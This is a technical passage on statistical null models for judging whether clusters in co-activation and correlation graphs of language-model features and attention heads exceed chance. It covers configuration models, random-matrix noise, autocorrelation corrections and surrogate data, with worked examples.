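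The partial configuration model ignores the row totals and keeps the column totals on average. Feature i is then active on each token with the same probability nᵢ/N, where nᵢ is its column total and N is the number of tokens. The number of co-activations of features i and j follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability nᵢnⱼ/N².

The hypergeometric test also ignores the row totals, but keeps the column totals exactly. It places feature j on nⱼ randomly chosen tokens and asks how many of them are among the nᵢ tokens of feature i. The probability of exactly x co-activations is

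P(x) = (nᵢ choose x) × (N − nᵢ choose nⱼ − x) / (N choose nⱼ)

This is the null hypothesis behind the z-score in the first section.

| Null model | Column totals (features) | Row totals (tokens) | Source of the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Exact | Exact | Random tables |
| Bipartite configuration model | On average | On average | Poisson–binomial distribution |
| Partial configuration model | On average | Ignored | Binomial distribution |
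| Hypergeometric test | Exact | Ignored | Hypergeometric distribution |

Keeping the column totals exact, rather than only correct on average, matters mainly for common features. For A and B, the standard deviation of the number of co-activations is 12 if the totals are exact and 14 if they can vary. For two features that each fire on half of all tokens, the figures are 25 and 43. For two that each fire on 1% of tokens, there is almost no difference.

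A model that keeps neither set of totals is much less useful. Saracco and colleagues projected a table of film ratings onto the films, linking films that the same people liked. When their null model kept only the total number of ratings, the test linked only the most popular films. The full bipartite configuration model produced recognisable communities, including family films, classic Hollywood films and films with elements of horror.

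These models need a table of zeros and ones. *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks* (Gallo, Saracco and Squartini, 2025) extends the approach to tables that also contain −1, such as records of votes for and against bills. Such a table could record when a neuron is strongly positive or strongly negative.

### The correction for uneven tokens

The two models that ignore row totals underestimate how often unrelated features coincide when some tokens have many more active features than others. To see by how much, let kₜ be the number of active features on token t, and let L be the total number of active entries in the table. If the table is sparse, feature i is active on token t with probability of about nᵢkₜ/L. The expected number of co-activations of features i and j is therefore

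Σ (nᵢkₜ/L) × (nⱼkₜ/L) = nᵢnⱼ × Σkₜ² / L²

where the sum runs over the tokens. Writing ⟨k⟩ for the average of kₜ and ⟨k²⟩ for the average of its square, L is N⟨k⟩ and Σkₜ² is N⟨k²⟩. The expected number becomes

(nᵢnⱼ/N) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩²

The first factor is what the models without row totals predict. The second is 1 if all tokens have the same number of active features, and greater than 1 otherwise.

Two unrelated features that fire on 100 and 200 of 10,000 tokens should coincide 100 × 200/10,000 = 2 times on average, or 3 times if ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² is 1.5. The ratio would be 1.5 if half of the tokens had 12 active features and the other half had 70. About 85 of the first feature's 100 tokens and 171 of the second's 200 would then be in the half with 70 active features, so the two features would coincide more often than if they were spread evenly over all 10,000 tokens.

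The error is small for one pair in a short text, but it grows with corpus size. In a million tokens, two features with the same firing rates should coincide 300 times, while the expected count under the hypergeometric test is 200, with a standard deviation of 14. A typical pair of unrelated features would therefore have a z-score of about 7, and nearly every such pair would look significant. A researcher who drew an edge for each significant pair would get a dense graph of features that share only a tendency to fire on busy tokens.

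The design of the SAE determines whether the correction is necessary. A TopK SAE activates the same number of features on every token, so the ratio is exactly 1. Unrelated features then coincide slightly less often than the simple formula predicts, by about 2% with 41 active features, because each active feature takes a place that another could have had. But the totals vary again if the researcher counts only coefficients above a threshold, removes some features, or uses sentences or longer windows instead of tokens.

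JumpReLU SAEs have uneven totals from the start, and so do BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the number of active features only on average over a batch of tokens. In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a feature fires on one token can also depend on the other tokens in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) makes co-activation counts reproducible by using a fixed threshold for each feature, chosen on 5 million tokens to match the feature's original firing rate as closely as possible.

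The correction is accurate only for sparse tables. If a feature fires on half of 10,000 tokens and the average token has 41 active features, the correction gives that feature a probability of 1.2 of being active on a token with 100 active features. For features this common, the full bipartite configuration model is better because its probabilities cannot exceed 1.

### Four null models on the same data

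Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, measured how much the choice of null model matters. They applied all four models to three tables: organisms and the gene families they contain, countries and the products they export, and ingredients and the recipes that use them. In each case they counted the pairs that shared significantly more items than expected, using a cut-off of 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction.

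| Pairs tested | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² | Curveball | Full configuration model | Partial configuration model | Hypergeometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 1.87 | 882 | 604 | 2,021 | 2,067 |
| Countries | 1.26 | 672 | 291 | 907 | 1,532 |
| Ingredients | 1.02 | 373 | 228 | 236 | 293 |

They used Curveball as the benchmark because it keeps the most information, though they noted that it is a hypothesis and not the truth. The full configuration model found only pairs that Curveball also found, and it missed 32% to 57% of Curveball's pairs. For organisms and countries, the two models that ignore row totals found all of Curveball's pairs and many more. Under the hypergeometric test, 96% of all pairs of organisms were significant.

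Two errors explain most of these differences. Ignoring uneven row totals makes the expected number of shared items too low, so the test flags pairs that are consistent with chance. Preserving totals only on average makes the standard deviation too large, so the test misses some pairs that do exceed chance. The partial configuration model has both errors, and because they partly cancel out, it produced fewer extra pairs than the hypergeometric test.

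The recipes have nearly even totals, so there is little to correct. All three formulas slightly overestimated the expected number for the recipes and missed some of the pairs that Curveball found. This is probably because the average recipe has fewer than six ingredients, so each ingredient takes up a much larger share of the available places than one of 41 active features does. The hypergeometric test came closest to Curveball, and its standard deviation was also the most accurate on all three tables. Catalano and Mantegna could not fully explain this.

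They therefore combined the expected number from the full configuration model with the standard deviation from the hypergeometric test. This hybrid found 761 of Curveball's 882 pairs of organisms and no others. For countries, it found 651 of Curveball's 672 pairs and 100 that Curveball did not.

Saracco and colleagues suggest that the partial model is accurate enough when the standard deviation of the row totals is less than half their mean, i.e. when ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² is below 1.25. The countries are just above this limit, and about a quarter of the pairs that the partial model found there were not significant under Curveball. The rule also does not account for the amount of data. If chance alone produces 250 co-activations and the model predicts 200, the z-score is 3.5. For a large corpus, a researcher should therefore apply the correction even when the totals are only moderately uneven.

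Cimini and colleagues compared the same four null models on 307 scientific fields, linking fields in which the same countries are strong. At the same p-value cut-off, the number of significant edges could differ between models by a factor of ten. The models agreed much better when the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each, so that all four graphs had the same number of edges. With about 20% of all possible edges, the four graphs divided into largely the same four communities. Agreement also improved at equal density on most of the other datasets they tried, though for film ratings the communities agreed little better than they had with a shared cut-off.

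The null models rank the pairs in a similar order but set different thresholds for exceeding chance. A cluster that appears under all four models at equal density does not depend on which one is used. But this agreement does not test significance, because fixing the density keeps the same number of edges even if all the features are unrelated.

### How many random tables a test needs

Curveball is the most faithful of the four models, but it is impractical for testing every pair in a large dictionary. With 134 million pairs and a Bonferroni correction, a researcher would need at least 2.7 billion random tables for a cut-off of 0.05, or 13.4 billion for a cut-off of 0.01. Each table also requires a new matrix product XᵀX, which takes a lot of computation according to *Backbone* (2021), which describes software for this test.

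Controlling the false discovery rate requires far fewer random tables if many pairs are related. If a million pairs pass at a rate of 0.05, the cut-off is 0.05 × 1,000,000/134,000,000, or about 0.0004, and around 2,700 tables are enough. Saracco and colleagues prefer this method because the Bonferroni correction often leaves very few edges, or none. The formulas need no simulation. For a TopK SAE at token level, the hypergeometric test takes little compute, and its results are close to Curveball's because the row totals are equal.

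A test of the whole graph needs far fewer tables because it compares only one number, such as the highest modularity. With 999 random tables, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, whatever the size of the dictionary. But Peixoto's objection still applies. Under the null hypothesis, no two features are related beyond what the totals explain, and features for the two halves of a common phrase violate this. A graph built from real text will therefore almost always differ from the random ones, whether or not its features form separate groups.

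## Null models for correlation graphs

Curveball and the related formulas randomise a table of zeros and ones, which suits SAE features. Attention heads and the individual numbers in the residual stream (4,096 per token in Llama-3.1-8B) have no off state. Researchers therefore usually link such units by Pearson correlation, which gives nearly every pair a weight, often a negative one. These weights also constrain each other, so a null model that shuffles them freely represents chance poorly.

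### Which matrices are possible

If unit A correlates with B at a, and B correlates with C at b, then the correlation between A and C must lie in the range

ab ± √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

With a and b at 0.9, this gives the minimum of 0.62 mentioned in the first section. Double-edge swaps ignore this constraint. Suppose A, B and C correlate with each other at 0.9, and so do D and E. A swap replaces the edges A–C and D–E with A–E and D–C, which leaves A and C with a correlation of 0, although both still correlate with B at 0.9. If each series has a variance of 1, the combined series A − B + C would have a variance of 3 − 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.6. Variances cannot be negative, so no activations could produce this graph.

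A correlation matrix is valid only if every weighted sum of the units has nonnegative variance. Masuda and colleagues note in their review that a matrix filled with independent random numbers between −1 and 1 almost never meets this condition unless it is small. Rewired correlation graphs usually fail it too.

### Ordinary modularity on correlations

The formula kᵢkⱼ/2m also changes its meaning when the edge weights are correlations, as MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2014) show in *Community detection for correlation matrices*. Rescale every unit's series x to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let S be the sum of all the series. A unit's strength is the sum of its correlations with all units, including itself, which equals its covariance with S. The total of all strengths, 2m, is the variance of S. Therefore

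kᵢkⱼ/2m = Cov(xᵢ, S) × Cov(xⱼ, S) / Var(S) = Corr(xᵢ, S) × Corr(xⱼ, S)

Under ordinary modularity, two units that each correlate at 0.6 with the sum have an expected correlation of 0.36, so an observed correlation of 0.3 would count against grouping them. But if all units were independent, the expected correlation between any two would be 0.

The error depends on group sizes. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider 1,000 units in eight groups, with perfect correlation inside each group and none between groups. When all groups have 125 units, the formula gives 0.125 for every pair, which favours no group. When the sizes range from 4 to 502, it gives 0.75 for pairs in the largest group and almost 0 for pairs in the smallest. It also gives 0.37 for pairs between the two largest groups, which are uncorrelated.

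The correct partition still scores highest in this idealised case, because only pairs in the same group exceed their expected correlation. But real groups contain both strong and weak correlations. If the average correlation is similar in all groups, a pair in the largest group lowers the score if its correlation is below about 75% of that average, while in the smallest group almost any positive correlation raises the score.

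Adjusting the resolution parameter γ does not solve this, because γ multiplies all the expected values by the same number. MacMahon and Garlaschelli calculate that γ would have to be about 0.03 to make the error small, which amounts to removing the null model. Masuda and colleagues report in their review that, on test data with groups of different sizes, a null model with the same expected correlation for every pair finds the groups better than the ordinary formula.

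### The noise edge

MacMahon and Garlaschelli use the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix to work out which correlations sampling noise could produce and subtract them. Each eigenvector v gives every unit a weight, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the weighted sum. For N units, the eigenvalues add up to N, so their average is 1.

If the units were independent and the text endless, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a finite sample, chance correlations spread the eigenvalues out. For N independent units and T independent samples, random matrix theory predicts that nearly all of them lie below the noise edge

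λ₊ = (1 + √(N/T))²

The prediction becomes exact as N and T grow in proportion.

| Units | Samples | Noise edge λ₊ |
|---|---|---|
| 144 heads (GPT-2 Small) | 100,000 | 1.08 |
| 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) | 49,152 | 1.31 |
| 4,096 residual-stream units | 100,000 | 1.45 |
| 4,096 residual-stream units | 1,000 | 9.1 |

The second row uses the number of tokens in Li and colleagues' study of attention heads.

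A group of n units that all correlate at r with each other, and with nothing else, has a true eigenvalue of 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten units that correlate at 0.1 therefore produce an eigenvalue of 1.9. This is far above the edge for 144 heads and 100,000 tokens, but noise would hide it among 4,096 units measured on 1,000 tokens. With so few tokens, at least 3,097 of the eigenvalues are 0. The other 999 must add up to 4,096, so they average 4.1 even if no two units are related. MacMahon and Garlaschelli require more samples than units for this reason.

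Having slightly more samples than units isn't enough to make the noise small. In *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks*, Sarzynska, Leicht and colleagues (2014) correlated dengue fever cases across at most 59 provinces of Peru in 60-week windows. With 59 provinces and 60 weeks, the noise edge is about 4.

The formula also assumes that samples are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. If 100,000 tokens held only as much information as 5,000 independent ones, the edge for 144 heads would be 1.37 instead of 1.08, and an eigenvalue of 1.2 would be within the range expected by chance. For small matrices, MacMahon and Garlaschelli recommend shuffling each series separately and measuring the edge from the shuffled data. This avoids the large-matrix formula but still treats samples as interchangeable, so it does not correct for dependence between tokens.

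### Subtracting the noise and the shared mode

Each eigenvector contributes λvᵢvⱼ to the correlation between units i and j, and these contributions add up to the whole matrix. MacMahon and Garlaschelli sort them into three parts:

correlation = noise + shared mode + group part

The noise is the contribution of all eigenvalues up to λ₊. The shared mode is the contribution of the largest eigenvalue, if its eigenvector gives all units positive weights, meaning that they rise and fall together. The group part is the contribution of the remaining eigenvalues.

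They illustrate this with the daily returns of 445 American stocks over 2,500 days. The noise edge is about 2, but the largest eigenvalue is about 175, as an average correlation of about 0.39 between all stocks would produce. This shared mode reflects movements of the whole market. A few other eigenvalues also exceed the edge, and these contain the information about groups of stocks.

The new modularity is the sum of the group part over all pairs in the same community, divided by a constant. If only the noise is subtracted and the shared mode is strong, nearly every pair has a positive remainder, so the best partition puts all the units in one community. Subtracting the shared mode as well allows the search to find smaller groups. A strong shared mode also lowers the noise edge, because the eigenvalues must still add up to N. The review by Masuda and colleagues gives the corrected edge as

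(1 − λₘₐₓ/N) × λ₊

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. For the stocks this is about 1.2, so an eigenvalue of 1.5 would count as noise without the correction and as part of the group structure with it.

In the best partition, the remaining correlations between any two communities add up to zero or less, because merging two communities with a positive sum would raise the score. Apparent opposition between communities is therefore a consequence of the method, not a discovery about the units.

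The review describes a study of gene expression in single neurons of the mouse biological clock, where strong synchrony obscures any smaller groups. Thresholding and ordinary modularity both failed to separate the neurons into groups that were positively correlated within themselves and negatively correlated with each other. The new modularity found an inner and an outer population, whose relative size depended on day length.

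If the units are independent, almost no group part is left to cluster, which protects against finding communities in noise. But an eigenvalue can exceed the edge without any communities. Heads whose correlations fade gradually with the number of layers between them would also produce large eigenvalues, like the compounds arranged along a line in the molecular-weight graph. MacMahon and Garlaschelli also acknowledge that removing the largest eigenvalue may alter the rest of the structure. If its eigenvector has both positive and negative weights, it may separate two groups of units, in which case subtracting it would remove the strongest division in the data.

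### Generating random correlation matrices

The noise and shared mode come from the observed matrix, so they provide a baseline for the score but not the random matrices needed for a p-value. Two other null models generate random matrices by computing correlations from artificial data, which guarantees that each result is a valid correlation matrix.

Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer's algorithm generates random correlations that match the mean μ and variance σ² of the observed ones. It gives each unit L random numbers from one normal distribution, where L is the larger of 2 and (1 − μ²)/σ² rounded down. For each pair of units, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the products. It sets the mean and variance of the normal distribution so that these sums have mean μ and variance σ², then rescales the sums into correlations.

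If the observed correlations have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the algorithm uses L = 99 artificial samples, even if the real data had 100,000 tokens. It reproduces all the variation among the observed correlations as sampling noise, including any variation that real groups cause. It also treats all units alike, as a random graph with equal edge probabilities does, so the random matrices contain no counterpart to a head that correlates with most others.

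Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018), in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*, address the second problem. Their model keeps the strength of every unit, in this case the sum of its correlations with all other units:

1. Find the most random distribution of activity in which each unit has its observed variance and strength on average. This is always a multivariate normal distribution.
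2. Draw as many artificial samples from it as the real data contain.
3. Compute the correlation matrix of the artificial samples.
4. Repeat the last two steps for each random matrix.

The null model was tested on artificial data with 500 units in four groups. The original matrix had four eigenvalues well above the others, one for each group, while the random matrix had only one. The model therefore kept a shared mode and removed the groups.

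The fitting procedure is slow and often fails when there are fewer samples than units. The largest matrix used had 500 units. The procedure can easily handle the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, but not 4,096 units measured on 1,000 tokens. The review mentions a later version that fits the model by convex optimisation, for which reliable solution methods exist.

### How the null model changes the result

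Masuda, Kojaku and Sano searched for communities in five datasets, subtracting a different baseline from the correlations each time. They then repeated the search on 1,000 random matrices. These came from their own model when it supplied the baseline, and from Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer's algorithm for the other two baselines. The last three columns give the p-values:

| Data | Units | Samples | Configuration model | Noise only | Noise and shared mode |
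|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on school motivation | 30 | 686 | < 0.001 | 0.044 | 1.000 |
| Brain scans, person 1 | 264 | 4,760 | < 0.001 | 0.493 | 1.000 |
| Brain scans, person 2 | 264 | 4,760 | < 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.999 |
| Japanese stocks | 264 | 4,903 | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |
| American stocks | 325 | 5,323 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |

With the configuration model as the baseline, all five datasets have significant communities. With the noise and shared mode as the baseline, none do, and the real data score lower than the random matrices. This second result is weak evidence against communities. The random matrices contain as much variation as the real ones, but all of it comes from a few artificial samples, so the random matrices can have high scores themselves.

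The significant results for stocks in the "noise only" column are no better as evidence for communities. The search put all the stocks in a single community, and both the real and the random scores were 1.00 to two decimal places. The p-values are low only because the random scores hardly vary.

Masuda, Kojaku and Sano also ran the search on matrices generated by their own model, which should contain no communities. They found significant communities in all five when the baseline was the same average correlation for every pair, as in Hirschberger, Qi and Steuer's algorithm, and in two when the baseline was zero correlation. The noise-only baseline gave one false positive, for the small questionnaire dataset, and the baseline combining noise with a shared mode gave none. But the test with this last baseline was never significant on the real data either, so it may have little power.

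The brain scans allow a comparison with known brain systems. With the configuration model, two regions of the same system were about twice as likely to share a community as two random regions. The ratio was between 1.3 and 1.5 for the other two baselines. However, the noise-only baseline produced the most similar communities in the two people, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.31 for the configuration model. The choice of baseline therefore depends on whether a researcher judges the methods by agreement with known labels or by reproducibility.

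Whether a graph has more triangles than expected by chance also depends on the null model. In all five datasets, a weighted measure of how many triangles the graph contains was significantly higher than for independent noise, but significantly lower than for the configuration model.

### Removing a shared signal by regression

Researchers can also remove a shared signal before they compute the correlations. They fit each unit's series to the shared signal g by linear regression and correlate what is left. If units i and j correlate at r with each other, and at a and b with the shared signal, the new correlation is

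(r − ab) / √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

If g is the sum of all units, the numerator equals the observed minus the expected correlation in ordinary modularity. Ordinary modularity on correlations therefore already removes a shared signal, but without rescaling by the denominator.

Regressing out a shared signal can turn positive correlations into negative ones. If two heads correlate at 0.4 with each other and at 0.7 with the shared signal, their correlation after the regression is (0.4 − 0.49)/0.51 = −0.18. If the shared signal is the average of the units, some negative correlations are unavoidable, because the remaining series add up to zero at every token. Suppose half of the heads follow one signal and the other half follow an independent signal of equal strength. Subtracting the average leaves the first half with half the difference between the two signals and the second half with the same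 series with the sign flipped, so the two unrelated groups appear perfectly anticorrelated.

Li and colleagues regressed out the size of the residual stream, which is not an average of the heads' series, so removing it does not force negative correlations in this way. They dropped the negative correlations anyway to avoid the problem, then used ordinary modularity and double-edge swaps. Their null model therefore still has the faults described above, although the exact formula for kᵢkⱼ/2m no longer holds without the negative values.

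A more thorough approach removes the influence of all other units from each pair, which gives partial correlations. This separates direct relations from indirect ones, but it can eliminate the clusters a researcher is looking for. If 30 units all correlate at 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation between any two is only 0.03, because the other 28 account for most of what they share. Partial correlations are also noisier. For 4,096 units and 5,000 independent samples, the standard deviation due to chance is about 0.033, compared with 0.014 for ordinary correlations.

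### Negative edges and thresholds

Most clustering software expects positive weights, but setting negative correlations to zero makes units that oppose each other look unrelated. It also inflates each unit's strength, the sum of its weights, because positive and negative noise no longer cancel out. In 1,000 independent samples, the correlations between unrelated units scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.032. Setting the negative ones to zero raises their average to 0.013. A unit among 4,096 unrelated ones would then have a strength of about 52, while a real group of 50 units that correlate at 0.3 would add only 15 to each member's strength. With 144 heads and 100,000 samples, noise adds just 0.2.

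Taking absolute values keeps the size of the negative correlations but places negatively correlated units in the same cluster. Sarzynska and colleagues instead used (r + 1)/2 as the edge weight. This preserves the order of the correlations but gives uncorrelated provinces a weight of 0.5, so most of the graph's total weight does not help identify which provinces belong together.

Signed modularity treats the positive and negative edges as two graphs and combines their scores. Masuda and colleagues object in their review that this assumes the two sets of edges can be randomized independently, which is impossible for correlations. MacMahon and Garlaschelli's modularity avoids the problem because it uses the whole correlation matrix, including its signs.

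Thresholding removes the negative edges along with the weak positive ones. MacMahon and Garlaschelli point out that a single threshold can erase an entire group if its correlations are weaker than those elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.5, a group of 100 heads that correlate at 0.3 would disappear, although in 100,000 independent samples each of those correlations would be about 95 standard deviations from zero. The review recommends reporting results for a wide range of thresholds or comparing them with a suitable null model. For that comparison, the researcher should generate random correlation matrices from artificial or shuffled data and apply the same threshold to each, instead of rewiring the thresholded real graph.

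## Dependent tokens and graphs that change with context

The tests described so far assume that tokens are interchangeable draws from a single source and that the co-activation graph is fixed. Neither assumption holds for text. A feature that fires on one token often fires on the next, documents stay on a topic, and two features may be active together only in computer code or only in French. Dependence between tokens makes chance correlations larger than the tests allow for. Pooling different contexts can create clusters that don't exist in any of them and hide clusters specific to one context.

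### How many independent tokens a text is worth

Suppose two attention heads are unrelated, but each head's activity is autocorrelated, meaning that its value at one token correlates with its values at nearby tokens. Let a and b be the two heads' correlations between neighbouring tokens. If these decay geometrically, tokens k places apart correlate at aᵏ and bᵏ. The correlation between the two heads, measured over N tokens, then has a variance of about

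(1/N) × (1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …) = (1/N) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

With independent tokens, the variance would be 1/N. The N tokens are therefore worth only

N × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

independent ones, a number called the effective sample size. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, trace this formula to a 1935 paper by the statistician Bartlett. If a and b are both 0.9, then 100,000 tokens are worth 100,000 × 0.19/1.81, or about 10,500. Chance correlations then have a standard deviation of 0.010 instead of 0.003, so a correlation of 0.01 has a z-score of 1.0, not 3.2.

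Afyouni and colleagues show how many false edges this can produce. They correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in a different person, so every true correlation was zero. A test that ignored autocorrelation found 40 of the 114 correlations significant at the 5% level, compared with 3 after correction.

The correction differs between pairs. If b is 0, the effective sample size is N, however persistent the first head is. But two persistent heads can have a large correlation by chance, so a fixed threshold gives persistent heads more false edges, mostly to each other, and these heads may then look like a cluster. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, found a similar effect when they reconstructed eight properties of speech from the brain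 activity of 121 listeners. One of the highest correlations was for the loudness of the speech filtered to a narrow band around one cycle per second. This signal contains hardly any information about the speech, but it is easy to match because it is so slow and regular.

### Persistence in SAE features

Most SAE features persist much less than this from one token to the next. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how many consecutive tokens a feature stays active for, using the 1,000 most active features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B. The average was 1.1 tokens in the first layer and rose to 1.8 in deeper layers. When the tokens within each text were shuffled, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3. A few features remained active for tens of tokens.

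If runs start and end at random, a feature that fires on 5% of tokens, in runs averaging 1.8 tokens, has a correlation of about 0.42 between neighbouring tokens. For two such features, 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 71,000 independent tokens. If the runs average 25 tokens instead, the equivalent is only about 4,300.

Run lengths underestimate the problem, because a feature can stop firing and start again later in the same document. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the autocorrelation of the model's activations does not fall to zero within a text. It levels off at a plateau, which is higher in deeper layers and reflects how often each feature fires in that particular text. Even a low plateau matters in long documents. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.1 between any two tokens of the same 1,000-token document. The variance then grows by a factor of

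1 + 999 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 11

and 100,000 tokens are worth about 9,100, fewer than in the example with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours.

The researcher can estimate the variance for autocorrelations of any shape by adding up the products of the two autocorrelations at every distance. The estimated autocorrelations are noisy at long distances. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the resulting variance can be negative, in which case the method uses 1/N instead. Afyouni and colleagues set the autocorrelation to zero beyond the distance at which it stops being significant. This could discard most of the dependence if the autocorrelation has a low plateau.

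Some newer SAEs make features persistent by design. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level information, such as the topic, stays the same throughout a text. If two features really were constant within each document, 100,000 tokens from 100 documents would be worth just 100 independent samples. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead give each feature a state that carries over from token to token:

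new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Training sets λ separately for each feature. If λ is 0.9, the state has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens even when the activations are independent across tokens. Correlating two such states therefore raises the same problem as in the example of 10,500 tokens.

### Null models that keep the order of the text

Correcting the variance is enough for a single pair, but testing clusters requires random activation tables. Randomly reordering a feature's activations destroys its persistence and makes the p-values too small, as *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out for time series in general. The random tables should therefore preserve each feature's persistence but break its alignment with the other features.

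Each feature must be randomised separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) shuffled whole tokens within a text, as did Cagnetta and Acevedo, so all of a token's activations moved together. This works for studying persistence, but it only reorders the rows of the activation table, so every co-activation count stays the same.

A circular shift moves the first d entries of a feature's series to the end. This preserves every run, except where the shift cuts the series or joins its two ends. The shift must be long enough to break the feature's alignment with other features. If a feature has runs of 25 tokens, shifting it by 5 places leaves most of each run where it was. *Assessment of resampling methods for causality testing* draws d at random between 5% and 95% of the series' length.

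For a single pair of series, a researcher can try every possible shift. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC\** (2026) does this quickly with a Fourier transform, but notes that the p-value is valid only if shifting leaves the statistics of unrelated series unchanged. Wrapping a series around can violate this condition. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) avoids wrapping by sliding a segment of one series up to N steps in either direction. Its conservative version counts a result as significant only if the unshifted value is among the top α(N + 1) of the 2N + 1 values. With N = 99 and a cut-off of 5%, the value must be in the top 5 of 199, about half as many as a standard test would allow, so the test has less power.

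Both versions assume that the series behaves the same way throughout, but language model activations do not. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation between tokens a fixed distance apart depends on their position in the text. The first token is an extreme case. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that its activations are 10 to 100 times larger than those of most other tokens. If several features fire at the start of every document, shifting each feature separately will scatter those activations, and the features will look like a cluster because they share a position. Researchers should exclude such tokens before shifting.

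Block permutation cuts the series into blocks and reorders them. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) discusses it as a method related to circular shifting. Blocks of 50 tokens separate only about 2% of pairs of neighbouring tokens, so short runs mostly stay intact. Reordering removes any dependence over hundreds of tokens unless the blocks stay within their document.

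A researcher can also swap whole documents, pairing one feature's activity on a document with another feature's activity on a different document of the same length. Geirnaert and colleagues recommend this for brain recordings because it leaves both signals unaltered. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* describes the same comparison for repeated experiments and notes that biologists seldom have enough independent trials for it. Interpretability researchers, however, usually have thousands of documents. Unlike shifting, swapping also keeps each activation at its original position in the text.

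| Null model, applied to each feature separately | What it keeps | What could explain a significant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle over the whole corpus | Total firing count | Shared topics, persistence or coincidence on particular tokens |
| Shuffle within topics | Firing count in each topic | Shared documents, persistence or coincidence on particular tokens |
| Shuffle within documents | Firing count in each document | Persistence or coincidence on particular tokens |
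| Block permutation within documents | The same, and most short runs | Coincidence on particular tokens or passages |
| Circular shift within documents | The same, and nearly all runs | Coincidence on particular tokens or passages, or at the same position |
| Swap of whole documents | Total firing count, runs and position | Shared topics, shared documents or coincidence on particular tokens |

Unlike Curveball, none of these null models preserves the number of active features on each token. Restricting Curveball to trades between tokens in the same document would preserve both that number and each feature's firing count in every document, but it would break up the runs.

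### Phase randomisation and sparse values

Phase randomisation is popular in brain research. A Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The phase determines where the wave's peaks fall. The researcher keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases at random and adds up the waves. The new series has the same autocorrelation as the original but is no longer aligned with other series. According to *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), the null hypothesis is that the data are linearly filtered Gaussian noise, meaning weighted sums of earlier random values drawn from a normal distribution.

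Adding many waves with random phases produces values that are close to normally distributed, whatever the original values were. *Surrogate-assisted network analysis of nonlinear time series* (2016) therefore limits plain phase randomisation to data that are themselves normally distributed. SAE features are far from normally distributed. A feature that equals 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After phase randomisation, about 46% of its values would be negative and almost none would exceed 0.5.

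Li and colleagues write that phase randomisation preserves the power spectrum and the marginal distribution (the distribution of values) of each attention head's activity. In fact, it preserves the mean and variance, but it preserves the whole distribution only if that distribution is normal. They measure activity as the length of a vector, which can't be negative, so its distribution can't be exactly normal.

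This makes little difference to the correlation between two heads with moderately skewed activity, because a sum over many tokens is nearly normal, but it matters a great deal for rare features. If two unrelated features with no persistence each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, they will share one token on average and have about a 1 in 300 chance of sharing five or more. A phase-randomised null model would put the chance of such a high correlation at about 1 in 37,000.

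Amplitude-adjusted versions of phase randomization restore the original values after the phases are randomized. According to *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, the basic version works if the series is long, its autocorrelation is not too strong and its values are close to normally distributed. A series with 99% zeros fails the last condition. An iterative version alternates between restoring the values and restoring the Fourier amplitudes, but *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* notes that a mismatch between the two can remain. *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* (2008) adds that these corrections may create correlations among the phases, which are supposed to be random. For sparse features, a circular shift is simpler and keeps every value exactly.

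### Two topics, two communities

A corpus of 100,000 tokens is half computer code and half recipes. Thirty features each fire on 10% of the code tokens and 1% of the recipe tokens, and another thirty each fire on 1% of the code tokens and 10% of the recipe tokens. Within each topic, all sixty features fire independently of one another and of which features fired on earlier tokens.

Each feature fires on 5,500 tokens. On average, two code features share 500 tokens in the code and 5 in the recipes, while a code feature and a recipe feature share 50 in each topic.

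| Pair | Observed together | Expected after a shuffle over the whole corpus | Expected after a shuffle within topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features of the same kind | 505 | 302.5 | 505 |
| One code and one recipe feature | 100 | 302.5 | 100 |

Compared with a shuffle over the whole corpus, these counts give z-scores of about 12 for pairs of the same kind and about −12 for mixed pairs. Drawing an edge between every pair with a z-score above 5 gives two fully linked groups of thirty features, with no edges between the groups. This graph has a modularity of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. Curveball would not prevent this result. Tokens in both topics have an average of 3.3 active features, so the row totals do not distinguish the topics, and every pair would share about 300 tokens in Curveball's random tables.

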